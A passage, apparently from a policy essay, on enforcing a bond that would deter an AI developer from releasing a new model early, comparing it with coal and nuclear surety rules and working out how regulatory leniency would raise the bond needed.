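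The deadline for collecting the bond is the hardest term to enforce. The coal regulators' fear of bankrupting the operator would rarely apply here, since $640 million is less than half a per cent of the cash and credit Anthropic had in September. But a government might still be lenient because it wants the new model for its own defence work, fears helping a foreign rival, or worries about the effect on a stock market in which AI companies make up a large share.

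Automatic payment would make it harder for the regulator to do nothing. The nuclear rules already require it when an owner fails to replace an expiring surety bond. The trustee and the surety could pay the forfeited amount into a separate account on the 31st day, unless the regulator had published a reason not to, which a court could review. The developer could still appeal, but it would not control the money during the appeal.

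This would not stop a determined government from excusing a company it considered too important to punish. Each waiver would also make the bond less of a deterrent to other developers. If developers expected the regulator to excuse half of all breaches, the chance of collection would fall from 90 to 45 per cent, and the bond needed to deter the same early release would double to about $1.27 billion.
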